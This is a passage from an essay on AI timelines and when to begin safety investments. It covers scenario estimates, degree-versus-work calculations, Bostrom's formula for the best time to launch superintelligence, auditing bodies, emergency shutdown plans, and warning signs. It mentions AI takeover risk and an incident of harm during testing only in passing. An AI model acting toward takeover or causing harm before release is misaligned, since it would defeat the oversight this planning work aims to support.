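| Enough people with good values hold power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| Relative value of the future | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

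The absolute values differ by a factor of about four, but both authors put 2035 first, at 1.29 and 1.54 times the value for 2027. An early date does worse partly because a sudden takeoff could make it easier for a small group to seize power. Taylor put the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% for 2027 and 7% for 2045. A late date does worse because China is more likely to lead by then, and both authors expect power to become more concentrated in that case. (Taylor's figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but 2045 still comes last.)

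Taylor and MacAskill call some of these numbers "illegible guesses". They admit that using a slightly different model or repeating the exercise on another day could easily have put 2027 first. They care more about the principle that people should count the value of the future as well as the reduction in takeover risk.

Each scenario sets the year of one milestone, but the scenarios also differ in takeoff speed. AI could speed up its own progress through better software, better chip designs or more chip production. Software improvements are the quickest, and companies will probably automate them first. If improvements are generally hard to make, AI will arrive later and take off more slowly. The later scenarios therefore probably include a longer period in which people can employ AI systems that are about as capable as humans and still under control.

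A later arrival also gives resources time to grow. The effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its members' time and money, has grown by an estimated 10–25% a year. At those rates, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

The three scenarios tie the length of takeoff to its date, so none fits someone who thinks companies could automate AI research by 2028 but most of the effects will take until 2040. She would expect AI assistance early and many years to use it, so projects that take years to produce results would keep more of their value for her than the 2027 scenario implies.

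### Whether to act on short timelines first

*What timelines to act on*, a post on Oscar Delaney's newsletter, gives several good reasons to prepare for an early arrival even if a later one seems more likely. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on AI safety, so each of them matters more. People can also predict an early arrival better, because they can see how companies develop AI now. And someone who prepares for 2028 can still start a longer project if little has happened by then, while someone who prepares for 2040 may have no time left to change course if AI arrives early.

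Delaney leans towards planning for the 30th percentile of one's timeline, which would be around 2033 on Ord's forecast. The choice also depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. For someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, most of the remaining danger probably lies in unusually early scenarios. Someone who thinks it almost certain may focus on late scenarios instead, because they would offer humanity's best chance of surviving.

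tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, works through a two-year master's degree in public policy that starts in January 2027. The degree makes a person 40% more effective until 2036, after which the rest of her career matters more. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, she can work for 7 years without the degree or 5 years with it, and 5 × 1.4 is also 7. When she spreads the arrival date over many years, the degree comes out slightly ahead.

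tlevin then replaces the arrival date with a distribution of when people will make the most important decisions about AI. Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts tlevin largely follows, gives AI research a 50% chance of full automation by March 2031. But he places only about 15% of the importance of all these decisions before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. If we count each percentage as points, a person who starts work at once earns 60 by 2036, and one who takes the degree earns 45 × 1.4, or 63.

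The ranking reverses when tlevin counts a person's work before 2029 as three times as effective as their work in 2029–2036. Starting immediately then scores 90 points, while the degree still scores 63. tlevin adapted the factor of three from survey answers to a slightly different question and says it may be totally wrong. With a factor below 1.2, the degree would still score higher. The choice therefore depends on how much more effective early work is, which a better forecast of the arrival date wouldn't settle.

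Community building is the main exception to acting on short timelines first. Delaney notes that it takes years of successive effort, which people can't rush at the end. If a field could grow by 20% a year but its members stop recruiting for three years to deal with urgent matters, it will then stay 42% smaller than it could have been until growth levels off. It might catch up after that, but possibly too late for the decisions that needed its people.

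A long transition also weakens the argument that plans are easier to lengthen than to shorten, because a student who notices the first large effects can still leave her doctorate for urgent work. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to hedge against an early arrival. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be betting on an early arrival rather than just hedging against it, though he isn't sure because it's hard to know everything they are working on.

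### Research that AI systems could continue

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people should start research they have no hope of finishing, because AI systems could take it over. He means theory that would take people decades to make practical, such as decision theory. Methods for inspecting or controlling current models may be useful soon, whether or not AI systems continue the work. Nesov's argument depends only on the order of events. People must make partial progress before AI systems can do research, and the systems must then do useful research before people lose the ability to direct them.

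In the comments, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that a company's AI agents are unlikely to pursue a research idea that its leaders don't respect, so researchers need to build credibility now. Jurkovic also suggested leaving projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy. The commenter johnswentworth replied that outsiders could use publicly available models for their own research. But Lucas Teixeira expected companies to reserve much of their computing power for themselves, and Thane Ruthenis thought they might stop offering their best models to the public.

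Charbel-Raphaël objected that short timelines still reduce the usefulness of long-term theory by about a factor of 10. Theory takes time away from testing current systems and from policy work, and a flawed theory could mislead the AI systems that inherit it. On this estimate, unfinished theory keeps about a tenth of the value it would have if finished, instead of none. A theorist who is sure she won't finish should continue only if the finished work would be more than ten times as valuable as her best quick alternative. If she has an even chance of finishing in time, it needs to be only about 1.8 times as valuable.

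### Building AGI and releasing it

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers how long people should wait before launching a superintelligent system. He counts only the interests of people alive today, most of whom will otherwise die of disease or old age. In his basic model, the yearly rate of death is *m*₀ = 1/40 before launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one, because he assumes that AI could restore everyone to the health of a 20-year-old. The risk that launching kills everyone starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r* as safety work progresses. The best time to launch is

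*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately if this is negative.

Suppose the initial risk is 50%. If safety work removes 20% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is 7.3 years, which brings the risk at launch down to 10%. If it removes 90% a year, the best wait is 1.7 years. If it removes only 1% a year, waiting reduces the risk so slowly that the best wait under the formula is zero, and the risk at launch is still 50%. People who also count future generations could reasonably accept much longer delays, but Bostrom leaves that case for later work.

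He acknowledges that launch may be a gradual process of advances and releases, but he treats it as a single moment to make the model clearer. His later versions split the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 ends when full AGI is technically ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause before people deploy it at scale. He expects safety research to be most productive at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can finally study the real system. Progress would be very fast for weeks or months and fast for about another year. It would then slow to roughly its Phase 1 rate for several years, and eventually to almost nothing.

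Under many assumptions, the best pause lasts a few months or years. In some scenarios, it is even worth hurrying through Phase 1 to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

Field-builders could aim for the start of Phase 2, since the year of fast progress that follows is long enough for a fellowship but not a doctorate. Competition could shorten the useful period further. Bostrom estimates any company's current lead at a few months, so a leader that paused alone might have time only for the first burst of progress. The split between phases also omits harm before release, which the Hugging Face incident showed can happen even during testing.

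Bostrom then drops the assumption that people know how dangerous the system is. At the start of Phase 2, the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing equals its current risk. Just before the first test, the average estimated risk is 40%. A pass lowers it to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%.

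The best plan in this model is to decide when to launch based on the test results, and no fixed date does as well. The tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

### Four investments

People investing in safety work can follow similar rules, though they have no equivalent of Bostrom's formal tests. The table lists possible signs for when to make each of four investments. The lag for an auditing body (an independent organisation that checks AI companies' safety claims) is an assumption.

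| Investment | Time to first benefits | Part of the transition it serves | Start or speed up if | Stop or change if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student outreach | About 3–8 years | Later years, when governments and firms need many informed people | Employers can't fill relevant posts | Recent recruits can't find useful work |
| Doctorate | 3–5 years or more | Middle and later years | New posts require deep expertise | AI systems can do the remaining research, or urgent work needs her now |
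| Auditing body | 2–3 years | From the first dangerous systems to their wide release | Companies or laws grant access | Companies ignore its findings, or a public inspectorate does the job better |
| Emergency plans | Weeks or months | The first months after a serious warning | Now, and again when technology or governments change | The plan relies on methods that no longer work |

Taylor and MacAskill expect outreach to school and university students to be much less valuable if companies automate AI research by 2027 than if they do so by 2035 or 2045. Organisers can't wait for an obvious sign before they begin, because their first recruits may need longer to train than the whole transition takes. They can track how people recruited two or three years ago are doing. If new researchers can no longer catch up with AI systems, organisers could direct students towards policy or oversight instead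 of closing the programme. If time seems short, they should stop recruiting school pupils first, because final-year university students can start work much sooner.

A doctoral student can reconsider the degree when she applies, after her first year, and whenever she gets a job offer. If a government begins hiring people to work on decisions it will make next year, she might take leave and return if the work proves less urgent than it seemed. tlevin is on a four-year leave from a master's degree and will probably not return. According to tlevin, a master's remains useful if transformative AI doesn't arrive early, whereas researchers preparing for a late arrival have to guess what AI development will look like by then. The student can reduce the risk of guessing wrong by choosing a question that doesn't depend on which companies or methods lead today.

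The founders of an auditing body need to hire specialists and persuade companies to give them access before they can produce a report, and governments may wait for several good reports before acting on them. Anthropic redacted key evidence even in METR's report. Founders who waited until a law required such reviews would spend the law's first years looking for staff. Founders could instead begin earlier with a small team and hire faster once they have access. The body would be most useful after a company builds a dangerous system and before it releases the system widely, but only if its findings can change the release decision.

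Emergency plans take the least time to prepare, and Taylor and MacAskill think detailed plans that use existing techniques are most valuable if AI arrives soon. Ord warns that governments waiting for certainty about timing will have time only for knee-jerk responses. A plan that sets out whom to call, which systems to shut down and what powers officials have would give them better options. It would also help funders use a late warning like the fire alarm in Cook and Corlouer's model. But because such a plan names particular companies, officials and methods, it can go out of date within months, and its writers have to keep revising it.

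### Signs and deadlines

A calendar deadline, such as a rule to stop recruiting students in 2030, is easy to follow but depends on a forecast being right. A planner who responds to signs of the transition can adjust if it comes early or late. But a sign is useful for starting a project only if it appears well before anyone needs the results. If the transition is fast, people have to start long projects before they have a clear sign, and can use later signs to redirect or stop them.

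Signs can also be false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the transition begins in a given year, and that a sign appears in 80% of years when it begins and 10% of years when it doesn't. When the sign appears, the chance that the transition has begun is only about 30%. That may justify spending a few weeks on an emergency plan, but a student who left her doctorate because of the sign would be responding to a false alarm about seven times out of ten. A second, independent sign of the same quality would raise the chance to 77%. But signs often aren't independent. For example, a company may announce that one new model has crossed two thresholds.

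False alarms can do more harm if the response is public. Bostrom lists many ways that a pause in AI development could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. Even campaigners who fail to get a pause may lose credibility if no catastrophe follows.

A planner may also miss a real sign because the companies that see it first don't publish it. She can watch things that companies don't control, such as new laws, job vacancies and the careers of former students, but those may change only after AI has become dangerous. Emergency plans need the earliest possible warning, so for those she may have to rely on incomplete evidence from companies.

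Sometimes people see a sign that plans should change but don't act on it. Bostrom describes how decision-makers could keep postponing a launch by thinking "not today" each time the date arrived. The director of a training programme could put off closing it in the same way. It helps to agree beforehand on the sign, the response and a fixed date for checking. A programme for school pupils might review its former members' careers every January and stop accepting applicants if, for two years in a row, fewer than half of those looking for relevant work had found it.
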